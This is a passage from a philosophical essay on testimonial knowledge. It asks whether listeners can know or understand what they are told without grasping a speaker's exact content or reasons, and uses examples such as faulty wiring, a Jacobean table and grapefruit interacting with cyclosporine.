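One might answer that Matt does know what Sally said, because the danger had passed once she decided to speak. Peet replies by extending the example to a longer walk, during which Matt hears many such remarks and takes them all to be intentional, though the chip produced most of them. Matt's beliefs about the cars have all been true, but he has usually been wrong about whether Sally meant to speak, so it is hard to credit him with knowing what she said on the one occasion when he happens to be right.

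A better objection is that Matt is safe from error mostly because of the mad scientist's chip. Longworth had already warned about examples in which something unusual in the surroundings makes up for a listener's poor understanding of what the speaker said, such as a bystander ready to correct him whenever he is about to make a mistake. Such examples tell us little about what a listener needs when he has no such help.

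The second case avoids this problem. Sally and Matt are investigating a chain of murders that they know one person committed. Sally is standing over the body of Frank, the latest victim, in a room covered with insane etchings. She phones Matt and says, "The murderer is clearly insane." She could mean Frank's murderer or the murderer they are investigating. These are different propositions, because somebody else might have killed Frank. Matt correctly takes her to mean the murderer they are investigating, but for all he can tell, she might have meant Frank's. Peet thinks it is clear that Matt still learns that the murderer they are investigating is insane.

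Sally may have said both things at once. Peet agrees that she probably had no single proposition in mind, but he thinks the problem still arises in a more realistic version of the story. Matt has spent the day on the murderer's links to gangs, and thinks of him as the gang-affiliated murderer. Sally has spent hers on the murderer's financial crimes, and she thinks of the gangs only because she notices a gang sign on the victim's arm just before she rings. If she had missed it, Matt's interpretation wouldn't have been among the things she meant, but he would still have believed it, and it would have been true.

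This is convincing, and it suggests what went wrong in Jones's case. Matt knows that all of these descriptions fit one man, so it doesn't matter which of them Sally has in mind. It does matter for Jones, because he doesn't know that the man on the train is the man on television. If that is right, a listener can gain knowledge without knowing exactly what the speaker said. She can get it slightly wrong, provided that other slightly wrong interpretations would also have given her true beliefs.

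Listeners who don't grasp exactly what a speaker means often don't gain knowledge, even if they end up with a true belief. In *Testimonial knowledge and content preservation*, Pollock (2023) recounts an example of Peet's in which Sally is hungry and asks Matt whether there is anything to eat. He says, "There isn't any food." He might mean that he has no food of his own, that neither he nor his housemate Tom has any, or that there is none he is willing to share. If Tom has a pie in the fridge, some of these are true and some are false. Sally could settle on a true one and still not know it, because she could easily have settled on a false one.

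This requirement doesn't exclude the commuter. If somebody asks her what the mechanic said, she can answer accurately, in her own language, "He said that the head gasket has failed." Someone could object that she knows only which words he used, not *what he said*, but could defend this only by saying that she understands the words too poorly. The requirement was supposed to settle how much understanding she needs, so the objection can't take that for granted.

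### Entertaining a thought

In *Understanding what was said*, Longworth (2018) rejects the idea behind the requirement, that understanding a speaker is always knowing that she said a particular thing. He argues that understanding is sometimes just entertaining what she said, or having the thought in mind without yet accepting or rejecting it.

Longworth explained part of the attraction of this view in 2010, although at that time he found fault with every account of understanding he considered. If Flo says that smoking is addictive, her listener should end up with a belief about smoking. But if understanding gives the listener only the fact that Flo said it, the listener must reason that what Flo said is true, that what Flo said is that smoking is addictive, and therefore that smoking is addictive. Longworth thinks that people can learn from others without believing the principles behind these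 steps, and even without the concepts needed to think them. A small child can learn from her father that the soup is hot, even though she probably has no views about the truth of what people say.

To understand a speaker, a listener must have the right thought in response to what the speaker said. If she just happened to be thinking that smoking is addictive while Flo said so in Finnish, she wouldn't have understood Flo. Longworth compares understanding to seeing. Someone who sees a chair is in a position to know that it is a chair, but she doesn't usually infer this from something she knows about her eyesight.

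Longworth also argues that a listener needs to have the thought in mind before she accepts it. Ian Rumfitt had proposed that understanding an utterance is a capacity to move between knowing that the utterance is true and knowing what it expresses. On this account, a listener might find out what she had accepted only after accepting it. Longworth compares her to a person with a strange form of blindsight, who can tell that her visual system has produced something but has to accept or reject it without any idea what it is. Accepting it would be rational only if she already had decisive grounds for trusting her eyes about everything.

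The hiker is worse off still, because she never finds out what she has accepted. She could reasonably agree that every glorp is a mulk only because she had such good grounds for trusting the botanist. It seems sensible to require that a listener with weaker grounds at least be able to entertain the claim.

But this requirement may be easy to meet. Longworth describes a case of Gareth Evans's in which a woman in a pub joins a conversation about someone called Louis, whom she has never heard of. After a while she says, "Louis was quite right to do that." Longworth finds it plausible that she can think about Louis, at least while talking with people who know who he is. If so, the commuter can probably think about head gaskets while talking with the mechanic. She can entertain and accept the thought that her own has failed, and on a generous view know it, without being able to say what a gasket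 does.

### Pollock and the Liberal View

Pollock gave this generous view a name, the Liberal View. On this view, it doesn't matter how poorly a listener understands a claim, so long as she grasps its content. The view is especially attractive to anyone whom Burge's patient has persuaded that a public language makes the right content easy to grasp. (Rooney's minimal understanding of religious doctrines is a near relative.)

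Pollock's objection that poor understanding makes a listener bad at recognising evidence bears on a condition that most philosophers place on knowledge, that the person has no undefeated defeater. Burge's proviso about stronger reasons serves the same purpose. Someone who understands a claim very poorly may well satisfy this condition, but only trivially, as Pollock later put it, because nothing she came across would have struck her as a reason against the claim. Her lack of defeaters therefore gives no assurance that the claim is true.

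Suppose a woman buys an oak table from an honest and expert dealer, who correctly tells her that it is Jacobean, meaning that it dates from the reign of James I (1603 to 1625). She knows that people use the word for old furniture, and vaguely thinks it might be a kind of varnish. A week later she finds the date 1742 carved into the underside. Anyone who knew what "Jacobean" meant would immediately begin to doubt the dealer. The date is misleading, because a later owner carved it to commemorate his wedding, but until somebody explains this it is an excellent reason for doubt. The woman sees no conflict, and happily tells her guests both that the table is Jacobean and that it has 1742 carved into it.

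Once she has found the date, it seems clear that she doesn't know her table is Jacobean. A buyer who understood the word and ignored the date would be unreasonable, and it would be odd if knowing less about furniture put her in a better position to know. A liberal can accept this and say that the date is a defeater whether or not she recognises it, so that she knew for a week and lost her knowledge when she found the date.

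Pollock's argument suggests the stronger claim that the woman's belief already had too little support on the day she bought the table, because she would have kept it whatever date she found. She would then be much like Quinn, who would have believed anything Kevin told him.

The comparison slightly understates what the woman can do. She would worry about her table if she read in the newspaper that the dealer was a swindler, or if another dealer looked at it and said, "That isn't Jacobean." So she can recognise evidence against the speaker and a flat denial in the same words. Even the hiker can do that much, and "only trivially" is therefore too strong for either of them. But the woman misses evidence about the table that doesn't come with the word "Jacobean", which is most of the evidence.

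The argument may also prove too much, because nobody can recognise all the evidence that bears on what they believe. If the mechanic had misread his test results and shown them to the taxi driver, she would have missed the mistake just as the woman missed the date, yet she seemed a very good candidate for knowledge. Pollock claims only that *many* beliefs resting on poor understanding fall short of knowledge, which leaves room for a line between the two cases. It would be reasonable to count only the defeaters that a listener might well come across by herself. That would include the date, since people turn tables over, but not the misread results, since people don't often check a mechanic's readings.

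### Letting the experts watch

The liberal's best reply is that a listener doesn't have to watch for defeaters herself if other people are doing it for her. Putnam depended on other people to tell elms from beeches, and she could depend on them to notice when evidence emerges against something she believes. A man who has read that the universe is about fourteen billion years old wouldn't recognise contrary evidence if he saw it. But astronomers would, and sooner or later he would read that the universe is older or younger than people had thought.

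That is a good reply for claims that many competent people are interested in, but it helps the woman with the table very little. No experts are checking her table, and the dealer won't see the date unless she invites him to look underneath. A patient is somewhat better off if she keeps seeing her doctor, who may notice that a new symptom doesn't fit arthritis even if she has no idea that it matters.

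Another problem with the reply is that the woman may not recognize an expert's warning. Suppose one of the guests knows about furniture, sees the date and says, "Oh, so it's Georgian." This contradicts the dealer, because the Georgian period began in 1714. But the woman doesn't know that the two periods don't overlap, and says happily, "Yes, Georgian *and* Jacobean." The guest has told her about the defeater, and she has missed it again. To benefit from other people's vigilance, she needs to understand enough to tell when they are disagreeing with her.

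The listener also needs somebody to be watching for errors. Levy, in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, reports an argument by Hrishikesh Joshi that laypeople, and experts too, lose their warrant for a claim unless people can see the experts answering even poor objections to it. That is a lot to ask, since there is no end of poor objections. But silence from the experts is reassuring only if they would have spoken up about an error. Astronomers would probably have said something by now if the universe were much younger than the textbooks say. Silence about the table isn't reassuring in the same way, because nobody would have said anything if it were wrong.

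### Milk in the fridge

The Liberal View assumes that listeners can easily grasp what a speaker tells them. Pollock (2023) questions whether they usually do, even when the sentence contains no difficult words. Pollock argues that no theory of content can make it both common and useful for a listener to believe exactly what the speaker said.

Suppose someone says, "There is milk in the fridge." If the content is only what the words strictly mean, every English speaker can understand it. But that content is true even if the only milk is a dried splash on the fridge's ceiling, or if somebody has mixed the milk with ketchup. A listener who wants milk for her coffee learns almost nothing from it, and probably knew it already. Some sentences are plainly false on this reading. "Every beer is in the bucket", for instance, would mean that every beer in the universe is in the bucket.

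If the content is instead what the speaker meant to convey, it is much more useful, because it includes that there is enough milk and that the milk is fresh enough to drink. But it then depends on assumptions that two people seldom share exactly. The speaker might count milk as fresh for ten days in the fridge and the listener for only three. If the milk is five days old, the listener forms a false belief from the speaker's true statement.

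Andreas Stokke and Anders Schoubye proposed a compromise, on which the content depends on the question under discussion. If an engineer asks what material is strong enough for a space shuttle that has to carry 35 tons and survive extreme temperatures and severe dust storms, then "Steel is strong enough" means strong enough for all of that. Pollock points out that the listener will also assume that the steel can stand the heat for longer than ten seconds and doesn't have to be three kilometres thick. If the content leaves these things out, she comes to believe more than it includes. If it includes them, along with everything else the speaker had in mind, she is unlikely to recover it exactly.

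A listener could guarantee that her belief exactly matches the speaker's thought by deciding to believe *whatever the speaker meant*. This is much like Recanati's deferential concept, applied to a whole sentence. Pollock calls it recovering the content parasitically, and objects that the listener wouldn't know what followed from her belief, what would count as evidence for it, or how to act on it. After a remark about the milk, for example, she wouldn't know whether to put the kettle on.

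The dilemma is hard only for those who insist that the listener's belief exactly match what the speaker meant. Kirkpatrick, in *Contextualism preserved*, hopes to keep the preservation of content while admitting that what people say depends on context. If the speaker bought the milk this morning, it makes no difference whether milk stays fresh for three days or ten. The listener believes something slightly different from what the speaker meant, but it is true, and she couldn't easily have been wrong about it. Like Matt when Sally phoned him about the murderer, she has what she needs, and it would be perverse to deny that she knows there is milk for her coffee. The woman with the table may believe exactly what her dealer said, but she doesn't know it. Pollock is open to dropping the demand for an exact match, and ends by suggesting that listeners may be able to form reliable beliefs without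 sharing the speaker's content at all.

Allowing that a listener can know without exact understanding would have a drawback, because people pass on what they hear. A listener who is challenged can usually refer the challenger to whoever told her, and so on back to someone who checked firsthand. If the content shifts a little with each telling, the fifth person in the chain may believe something that the first never said and couldn't defend. Nobody is likely to notice. Pollock cites work by the psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly suggesting that speakers often overestimate how well their listeners have understood them, and speakers seldom find out, because it is rude to ask a listener to prove that she understood.

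## Can an understanding of why something is true be passed on by telling?

A listener can grasp what someone tells her, and know that it is true, without having any idea why it is true. The apprentice at the garage, for example, knew that the head gasket had failed but not what makes gaskets fail. The mechanic could have told her that the usual cause is overheating. Would she then have understood why the gasket failed, or just known one more fact about it? Many philosophers think that a speaker can pass on facts but not understanding.

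### What it takes to understand why

Philosophers distinguish explanatory understanding, which is understanding why something is so, from understanding a subject, such as organic chemistry or New York. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, suspects that the difference is mostly one of grammar. It is hard to imagine someone who understands the Comanche dominance of the Great Plains but not how or why the Comanche dominated them. He assumes that both kinds require a grasp of how things depend on one another. Understanding a subject covers much more, though. A sentence is enough to explain why a train is late but not to explain organic chemistry, so examples from whole subjects will always make understanding look hard to pass on.

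The British philosopher Alison Hills has tried to say what this grasp consists in. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, quotes her list of six abilities. If a house burned down because of faulty wiring, someone who understands why believes that it burned down and that the wiring was the reason, and in the right circumstances she can do the following:

1. Follow somebody else's explanation of why the house burned down.
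2. Explain it in her own words.
3. Conclude from the faulty wiring that the house burned down, or probably did.
4. Draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, for example about the frayed lead of an old toaster.
5. Give the right explanation when she hears that the house burned down.
6. Give the right explanation in a similar case, such as a fire that started in an overloaded extension cable.

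The third ability is too demanding as stated, since most houses with faulty wiring don't burn down. It would be enough for her to see that the wiring is dangerous. The fifth requires very little, because a person who had only memorised the words "faulty wiring" could manage it. The similar cases are a much better test of understanding.

### The boy and the faulty wiring

The best-known example in this debate comes from Duncan Pritchard. He imagines that his house has burned down and his young son asks why. He tells the boy, truthfully, that faulty wiring was the cause, but the boy has no idea how faulty wiring might cause a fire. According to Pritchard, the boy now knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why.

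Cases like this support what Hazlett calls testimonial understanding pessimism, the view that "understanding cannot be transmitted by testimony in the same sense that propositional knowledge can". Propositional knowledge is knowledge that something is so. Testimonial understanding optimists deny the claim. Hazlett sets aside moral, religious and mathematical understanding, which raise questions of their own. Pessimists can accept that teachers are useful, because their claim only compares understanding with propositional knowledge. Linda Zagzebski, a pessimist, says that a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions that produce understanding, in the hope that the student will acquire it too, but she denies that the teacher can give it to the student directly.

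Hazlett doubts that the example separates knowing why from understanding why. Pritchard relies on intuition to show that the boy doesn't understand, but to show that the boy knows why, he relies on the theory that knowing why the house burned down is just knowing that it burned down because of such-and-such. Hazlett thinks that in ordinary speech the boy could say either that he knows faulty wiring was the cause but doesn't really know why the house burned down, or that he understands why it burned down (faulty wiring) but doesn't get how the fire started. Hills thinks that sentences like "you know why, but you don't understand why" sound perfectly natural to most people. Hazlett replies that it would be interesting to test that.

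He may well be right about the words "knowing why". But both of the boy's descriptions distinguish knowing that the wiring was the cause from seeing how it could have been the cause. A pessimist can state her view in those terms, without mentioning "knowing why".

Malfatti (2019), in *On Understanding and Testimony*, raises a different doubt. In her version, a fireman tells a five-year-old girl about the faulty wiring. Malfatti suggests that the girl doesn't understand the words because she doesn't know what faulty wiring is. If so, the girl is no better off than the commuter with the head gasket, and the example is not evidence about listeners who do grasp the claim.

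A tenant might know what wires and loose connections are but think of electricity as a sort of water, and so expect a loose connection to leak a little at worst. An electrician tells her that a loose connection behind the cooker burned the house down. She understands what he is saying, believes it and presumably knows it, but she can't see how a loose connection could have started a fire.

Some philosophers reply that anyone who knows a cause must already have some of the abilities on Hills's list. Hu describes a child who says that her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but has no idea what would have happened if she hadn't. She doesn't seem to know that her push was the cause. Morita accepts this, but says that the missing ability belongs to the concept of a cause, which the child needs before she can know any cause. The tenant has that concept, since she can say that the house would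 still be standing if the connection had been tight.

Sullivan goes further than Hu. She discusses a homeowner who learns that nine-volt batteries in a cardboard box started a basement fire, and suggests that anyone who knows this could also conclude that AA batteries would not have started it. Morita asks how, which is a fair question because the homeowner has heard nothing about what makes nine-volt batteries special. He also imagines a student, Alice, who reads in a reliable textbook that an ammonia molecule is pyramid-shaped and that this makes it polar, with a slight positive charge on one side and a slight negative charge on the other. Later she reads that a water molecule is bent. She could infer that water is probably polar too if she understood why ammonia's shape makes it polar, but she would have to look it up if she only trusted the textbook.

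### Five arguments for pessimism

So the tenant and Alice lack something, and a pessimist has to explain why a speaker can't give it to them. Hazlett collects five arguments of the same form. Each has a premise about what understanding is or requires, a premise that testimony can't supply it, and the conclusion that testimony can't transmit understanding.

| Premise about understanding | Premise about testimony |
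|---|---|
| Understanding is an intellectual achievement | Nothing that a person gets from testimony is an intellectual achievement |
| Understanding requires a feeling of insight | Testimony can't transmit feelings |
| Understanding is an ability | Testimony can't transmit abilities |
| Understanding is acquaintance with the thing understood | Testimony can't transmit acquaintance |
| Understanding is not propositional | Everything testimonial is propositional |

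Each argument also assumes that ordinary knowledge is different in the relevant respect. Otherwise it would prove that nobody can pass on knowledge either.

Pritchard's argument from achievement counts a success as an achievement only if the person overcame a significant obstacle or used a significant level of ability. But understanding can be effortless. In Hazlett's example, someone comes home to find her pillow in tatters and her dog nibbling a scrap of it, and she immediately understands why the pillow is in pieces. Learning from testimony can also be hard, as when a listener struggles to make out what a specialist is saying. Tanigawa (2025), in *Can Understanding Be Transmitted by Testimony?*, quotes Malfatti's diagnosis that the argument seems compelling because people compare easy knowledge with hard understanding. Her example of hard knowledge is "We cannot observe a superposition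 because of the phenomenon of decoherence."

The feeling of insight is the "a-ha!" that comes when something suddenly makes sense. Hazlett points out that the argument from this feeling is invalid, because testimony can transmit knowledge without transmitting everything that the knowledge requires. Knowing that a head gasket has failed requires the concept of a gasket. He thinks that testimony can't transmit concepts, but it can transmit the news about the gasket to people who already have the concept. The feeling also seems to be a result of understanding. When a driver whose car is lurching and straining realises that the parking brake is on, the "a-ha!" comes because she now understands what was wrong. People can even have the feeling without understanding anything. Malfatti describes a beginner in astronomy who can't make sense of the way some planets seem to move backwards. Someone tells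 her that the planets travel on small circles while they circle the earth, and everything seems to fit. The explanation is false, and she still doesn't understand what the planets are doing.

Hills's list makes the argument from ability look much stronger. Hazlett gives two replies. The first is that the abilities are consequences of understanding, not parts of it. On this view, a woman can explain climate change and predict the effects of various policies *because* she understands why it is happening. This doesn't settle much, since nobody would say she understood climate change if she had none of these abilities. His second reply is better. He denies that people can acquire abilities only by practice, and cites the chef Jacques Pépin's explanation of how to test whether meat is done. If you lightly touch the tip of your index finger to your thumb and press the muscle below the thumb, it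 feels like rare meat. With the middle finger added it feels like medium rare, with the ring finger medium, and with the little finger well done. Anyone who has read this can test a steak, because readers can already press things and notice how firm they are. Pépin only has to tell them what to compare.

The argument from acquaintance goes back to Plato. In the *Theaetetus*, jurors who reach the right verdict from hearsay, on a matter only an eyewitness could know, still lack *epistēmē*, which many scholars translate as "understanding". But a parent can understand why there are no ice cream bars left without having seen the children take them, and people can understand natural selection though nobody is acquainted with it as an eyewitness is with a robbery. Hazlett allows that some things, such as why a certain basketball formation works, may be impossible to understand without seeing them.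 Some ordinary knowledge may also be impossible to gain without seeing.

Zagzebski's argument, the last one, is that people often represent what they understand with maps, diagrams and models instead of sentences. Hazlett answers that they represent a lot of plain knowledge that way too. He knows exactly where Traverse City is in Michigan, but can convey it only by pointing to a spot on his hand, because the lower part of the state is shaped like a mitten. This is still knowledge *that* the city is there, and he can pass it on by testimony if pointing counts as testimony.

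### Seeing a connection

Most pessimists seem to be moved by a thought that none of these arguments quite captures. *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* (Grimm 2019) traces it to scholars of ancient philosophy, especially Myles Burnyeat. Burnyeat says that every schoolboy knows the difference between accepting that certain steps prove a theorem and seeing how those steps fit together. A teacher can tell him that the connection holds, but he has to see it himself.

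This would also solve a puzzle that Greco raises in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding* for anyone who thinks that understanding is systematic knowledge of causes. If teachers can pass on knowledge, and understanding is a kind of knowledge, why can't they pass on understanding? Burnyeat could answer that they pass on the pieces of knowledge but not the pupil's view of how those pieces fit together.

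However, the listener may already know enough to understand the explanation. Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, calls understanding easy if it takes no special knowledge or skill, and easy *for a particular person* if she has the knowledge and skill it takes. Suppose a baseball pitcher deliberately throws four bad balls, which lets the batter walk to first base. A spectator who has followed the game for years but never seen this tactic asks why. Her friend says that this batter is very good and the next one is poor. She understands at once, because she already knows how a good batter could hurt the team and only needed to learn how these two batters compare. A tourist at her first game might hear the same words and remain baffled.

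Grimm thinks people pass on this kind of understanding all the time. If you ask a friend why she is late and she says "Traffic," you understand why. If you ask why a dish is so spicy and hear that the cook put jalapeños in the pot, you understand that too. Grimm was once at Paddington Station when an announcer said that a passenger's illness had delayed the train to King's Cross, and he and everyone else on the platform then understood why it was late.

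This sort of understanding may be too slight to matter in the traffic case, but not everything that is easy for a particular person to understand is slight. Boyd describes an experienced boxer who has fought only right-handed opponents and is told that fighting a left-hander is just the same, except that she has to counter the left instead of the right. She may need nothing more, but only because she has trained for years. Pritchard says that a long putt is an achievement for Tiger Woods even though Woods finds it easy, and Boyd argues that Pritchard should say the same about an expert who understands something the moment she hears it.

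It is less clear that these speakers *transmit* understanding. Grimm compares handing someone a corkscrew with handing her a box of corkscrew parts. Handing her the parts arguably isn't giving her a corkscrew, because she still has to put it together. On this picture, the man who says "Traffic" gives his listener only the last screw she needs to complete a working corkscrew.

Malfatti (2020), in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, rejects all the arguments for pessimism that she considers. According to Tanigawa, she thinks the answer depends on what "transmit" means. On a strict conception, the listener has to depend entirely on the speaker, who gets all the credit. On a liberal one, testimony only has to play "a robust and salient causal role", and speaker and listener can share the credit. Understanding can't be transmitted in the strict sense, but neither can most knowledge, because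 listeners have to interpret what they hear and judge whether to trust it. The liberal conception gives no reason to rule out transmitting either.

The liberal conception may count too many cases as passing on understanding. A physics teacher who understands the tides might complain about feeling sick on a merry-go-round, and her remark might make a pupil suddenly see how the tides work. The remark would play a very salient causal role, but the teacher wouldn't be passing on her understanding. Malfatti could say that the remark's role isn't robust, since it wouldn't help most pupils. But an explanation of quantum mechanics wouldn't help most people either, and it can still pass on understanding to those who follow it.

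In a reply to Malfatti, Gilbertson points out that she only answers arguments against the transmission of understanding and gives none in favour of it. One argument she answers is that a person who takes something on trust leaves the reasons to the speaker, which someone who understands doesn't seem to do. Gilbertson finds a stronger version that escapes Malfatti's objection, but thinks it fails too. He then argues that understanding can be transmitted, though he thinks a puzzle about such transmission remains.

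### The speaker's grounds

Tanigawa accepts that understanding can be easy and that testimonial knowledge can be hard, and has no objection to the liberal conception, but still thinks pessimism is true. To defend it, Tanigawa borrows Jonathan Kvanvig's distinction between objective and subjective justification. A belief has objective justification if it has a reliable link to the truth, and subjective justification if the believer holds it by her own standards of what is true. Someone with a reliable intuition that it will rain tomorrow has only objective justification. Tanigawa thinks she knows that it will rain but doesn't understand it, because nothing she is aware of supports her belief.

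1. Testimony can't transmit subjective justification in the sense in which it transmits objective justification.
2. Knowledge requires objective justification.
3. Understanding requires subjective justification.
4. So testimony can't transmit understanding in the sense in which it transmits knowledge.

Pritchard has both kinds of justification for his belief about the wiring, a reliable link to the truth and grounds for holding it. When he tells his son, the boy's belief acquires the reliable link but not his father's grounds. The boy may have grounds of his own, such as that his father is usually right, but Tanigawa says these weren't transmitted, because they were never his father's grounds.

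One might object that the father could tell the boy his grounds as well. Tanigawa answers that this would be indirect, since whether the grounds justified the belief for the boy would depend on his background knowledge and abilities. On this view, objective justification passes to the listener with no further condition if the exchange succeeds.

That "so long as" stands for substantial conditions. An exchange succeeds only if the listener grasps the claim, and this too depends on her background knowledge, as the commuter found. It also fails if she would have believed the speaker whatever he said, as Quinn would have believed Kevin. If one likewise counted an explanation as successful only when the listener sees how the reasons bear on the conclusion, a successful explanation would pass on understanding unconditionally, and the contrast between direct and indirect transmission would disappear.

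Subjective justification isn't quite what the boy is missing, either. Suppose the apprentice has noticed that engines which overheat tend to need new gaskets soon afterwards. By her own standards, she has good grounds to believe that this gasket failed because the engine overheated. But she doesn't understand why it failed, because she has no idea what heat does to a gasket. This doesn't refute Tanigawa's argument, which needs only the premise that understanding *requires* subjective justification. But it does mean a speaker could pass on all his grounds for believing that one thing caused another and still leave the listener unable to see how.

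Telling passes on knowledge more easily than understanding, though the difference is smaller than Tanigawa claims. In *Social epistemology and the acquisition of understanding*, Gordon (2016) illustrates the difference by returning to the simple picture of transmission, on which believing a knowledgeable speaker is normally enough for knowledge. Philosophers have had to invent people like Quinn to cast doubt on this picture, but nobody would defend the same claim about understanding a subject. Gordon once believed everything a lecturer she trusted said about a difficult theory of the mind, but she didn't understand the theory until she had gone home and drawn several diagrams.

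### Telling, showing and explaining

Pessimists usually have in mind an exchange in which a speaker says that something is so and the listener believes it. Hazlett calls this the overly simple model of testimony, because speakers do many other things. They show people things, as when someone points to a picture and says, "Millipedes look like this." They tell stories that get a listener to see events from a certain point of view. They also explain, which involves more than stating a cause, since an explanation may use comparisons and the listener can interrupt with questions. In an example of Adam Green's, someone asks a father whether his daughter is an introvert. He replies that she steals the show at dinner parties, but that they exhaust her and she sometimes slips away for a break. The questioner ends up understanding the daughter better than if he had just said yes or no.

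The tenant's electrician could explain the fire in a few sentences. A loose connection makes it harder for the current to get through, so the connection heats up, and this one was touching dry wood. The tenant already knows that hot things can set dry wood on fire. She can now work out that a loose connection behind the fridge would be dangerous too, and that the fire wouldn't have started if she had switched the electricity off at the mains. These are the kind of new cases Hills asks about. A similar explanation would help Sullivan's homeowner. A nine-volt battery has both terminals side by side on top, so a stray bit of metal can easily join them and make the battery overheat, while an AA battery has them at opposite ends. Readers who didn't know this can probably now see why it would be sensible to tape over the top of an old nine-volt battery before throwing it in a drawer.

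Speakers can pass on understanding by explaining. A pessimist may say that this isn't testimony. Hazlett replies that when someone gains understanding from an explanation, the exchange can have three marks of testimony, two of which he takes from Sanford Goldberg. The listener would give up what she learned if she stopped finding the speaker credible. She may refer anyone who challenges her to the speaker, and she may blame the speaker if what she learned turns out to be wrong.

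The three marks are present in the tenant's case, but only for part of what she gained. If the electrician turns out to be a fraud, she should stop believing that loose connections heat up. She needn't stop believing that hot metal can set fire to dry wood, or that *if* loose connections heat up, one of them could have burned the house down. She relies on the electrician's word for the facts, but not for the link between them. Hazlett himself says that the marks are absent when one person persuades another with an argument, and a good explanation is partly an argument. A listener depends less on the speaker's word the more of the explanation she can see for herself.

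That gives Burnyeat some support, but the step that a listener has to see for herself can be very small. The tenant couldn't see how a loose connection leads to a fire, so the electrician split the explanation into two steps: a loose connection heats up, and the heat can start a fire. She took the first on trust and could already see the second. She still doesn't understand why a loose connection heats up. If she asks, he can split that step too, though eventually one of them will have to stop. But she doesn't need to understand everything that explains a fact to understand the fact, since otherwise only physicists would understand house fires.

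The speaker also doesn't have to understand what she is explaining. Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, adapts Lackey's story about Stella. Lilith is a science teacher who privately denies that people are warming the planet, but she studies the standard theory and teaches it well because she thinks a teacher should. Malfatti says that Lilith understands the theory but not climate change itself, because she doesn't accept the theory. Her pupils do accept it, so they come to understand something that their teacher doesn't. Tanigawa mentions a detective who understands a crime after hearing from several witnesses, none of whom understands it. In both cases the listeners got what they needed from other people's words, though it would be odd to say that a speaker passed on her own understanding.

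Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as testimony. The optimists are right that people can gain understanding from testimony if it includes explaining. But if testimony means only telling someone that something is so, the pessimists are right that grasping a claim and rightly trusting the speaker are usually enough for knowledge but often not for understanding, which also requires the listener to see how the reason could produce the result. In Boyd's easy cases she sees this without trying, so the requirement is easy to overlook.

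### What a bare answer conveys

People often get an answer without any explanation. In the least informative case, they learn only that something is so. If a neighbour rings to say that the house has burned down, she hasn't told the owner why. An electrician who had inspected the house might guess the cause, but he would be relying on what he already knew about the wiring.

An answer that names a cause conveys more, even to Pritchard's son, provided he knows roughly what "faulty wiring" means. He can stop worrying that a candle he left burning in his bedroom started the fire. He knows that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. He also knows to ask next how a wire can start a fire. He might even apply the answer to a new case by refusing to sleep at his grandmother's when he hears that her wiring is faulty. But he would be just as frightened by a loose wire in her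 battery-powered doorbell, and it wouldn't occur to him that she could make the house safe for the night by switching off the electricity.

A boy who is told that faulty wiring caused a fire knows the cause and understands a little of why it had that effect. An electrician who is told the same thing understands far more, because he could have supplied nearly all of the explanation himself. An answer given without an explanation therefore adds the most understanding for people who already nearly had it. Other listeners have to accept the answer as a fact and hope that somebody will explain it.

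An answer can also be so far beyond what a listener knows that he doesn't learn even the fact from it. Malfatti recounts an example in which an angel appears to Isaac Newton in a dream and tells him that gravity is not a force but an effect of the curvature of space-time. Newton is religious and believes every word. But he can't use the answer, because he has no concept of space-time and the answer contradicts much of what he has good reason to believe about gravity. Although no listener of his time was better prepared, the angel would first have had to teach him a good deal of nineteenth-century geometry.

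## What can be done with a fact one cannot explain

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates imagines a man who knows the road to Larissa, a town in northern Greece, and another who has never been there but has the right opinion about which road to take. Both will get there, and both can guide other people. Meno then wonders why anyone should value knowledge more than right opinion.

Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which according to legend ran away unless somebody tied them down. True opinions, he says, escape from people's minds unless they are tied down with "an account of the reason why", in the translation Haslanger gives to students in *Text Analysis Presentation*.

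By most modern standards, a traveller who got his directions from a reliable local knows the way to Larissa and doesn't just have a true opinion about it, even if he can't say why this road leads there. His belief may also be fairly stable, because if a stranger at an inn tells him he should have turned left, he has good reason to trust the local and keep going.

The traveller is in more trouble if the local told him to follow the river and a landslide has buried the river road. He still knows that this is the road to Larissa, but knowing it no longer helps him get there. Another traveller might also know that the road follows the river only to get round a hill, and that Larissa is on the plain beyond. This would have given her no advantage before the landslide, but now she could look for a path over the hill.

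### Grapefruit

A woman who has had a kidney transplant takes cyclosporine, a drug that keeps her immune system from attacking the new organ. Her doctor says, "Don't take this with grapefruit." She understands the instruction and has good reason to trust him, so she knows not to combine the two, but she doesn't know why.

A patient who has been warned not to have grapefruit with her medication can make most of the decisions she faces without knowing the reason. She turns down the half grapefruit at a hotel breakfast, reads the label on a carton of mixed juice, and tells her husband, who does the shopping. A pharmacologist with the same prescription would take the same precautions, and knowing the reason would not make them more effective.

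Doctors once knew little more than she does. According to *Cyclosporine and Herbal Supplement Interactions*, researchers studying alcohol and the blood-pressure drug felodipine in the late 1980s discovered by accident that grapefruit juice dramatically raised the amount of felodipine that reached the blood. What the juice was doing became clear only in a later study, but it would have been foolish to keep serving it to patients in the meantime.

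An enzyme in the gut wall, CYP3A4, breaks down part of each dose of some drugs before it reaches the blood. Grapefruit contains chemicals called furanocoumarins that disable the enzyme, so more of the drug gets through. Researchers have reported increases of more than 60 per cent with cyclosporine, a drug for which the margin between too little and too much is narrow.

Suppose somebody offers the woman a different fruit. She might guess that the acid is the problem and give up oranges too, or she might take her doctor literally and eat anything that isn't a grapefruit. Both policies are wrong. *Food–Drug Interactions with Fruit Juices* reports that orange juice made no significant difference to cyclosporine levels in pooled results, although an earlier review had found the opposite. Juice from the pomelo, a large relative of the grapefruit, did raise them. The American drug regulator, FDA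 (2012), warns that tangelos and Seville oranges, the bitter kind often used in marmalade, affect the same enzyme as grapefruit. She can probably eat an ordinary orange, but she should ask before eating marmalade.

With the explanation, she would have known to ask which fruits contain furanocoumarins. She would still have needed someone to tell her, because nobody can taste them.

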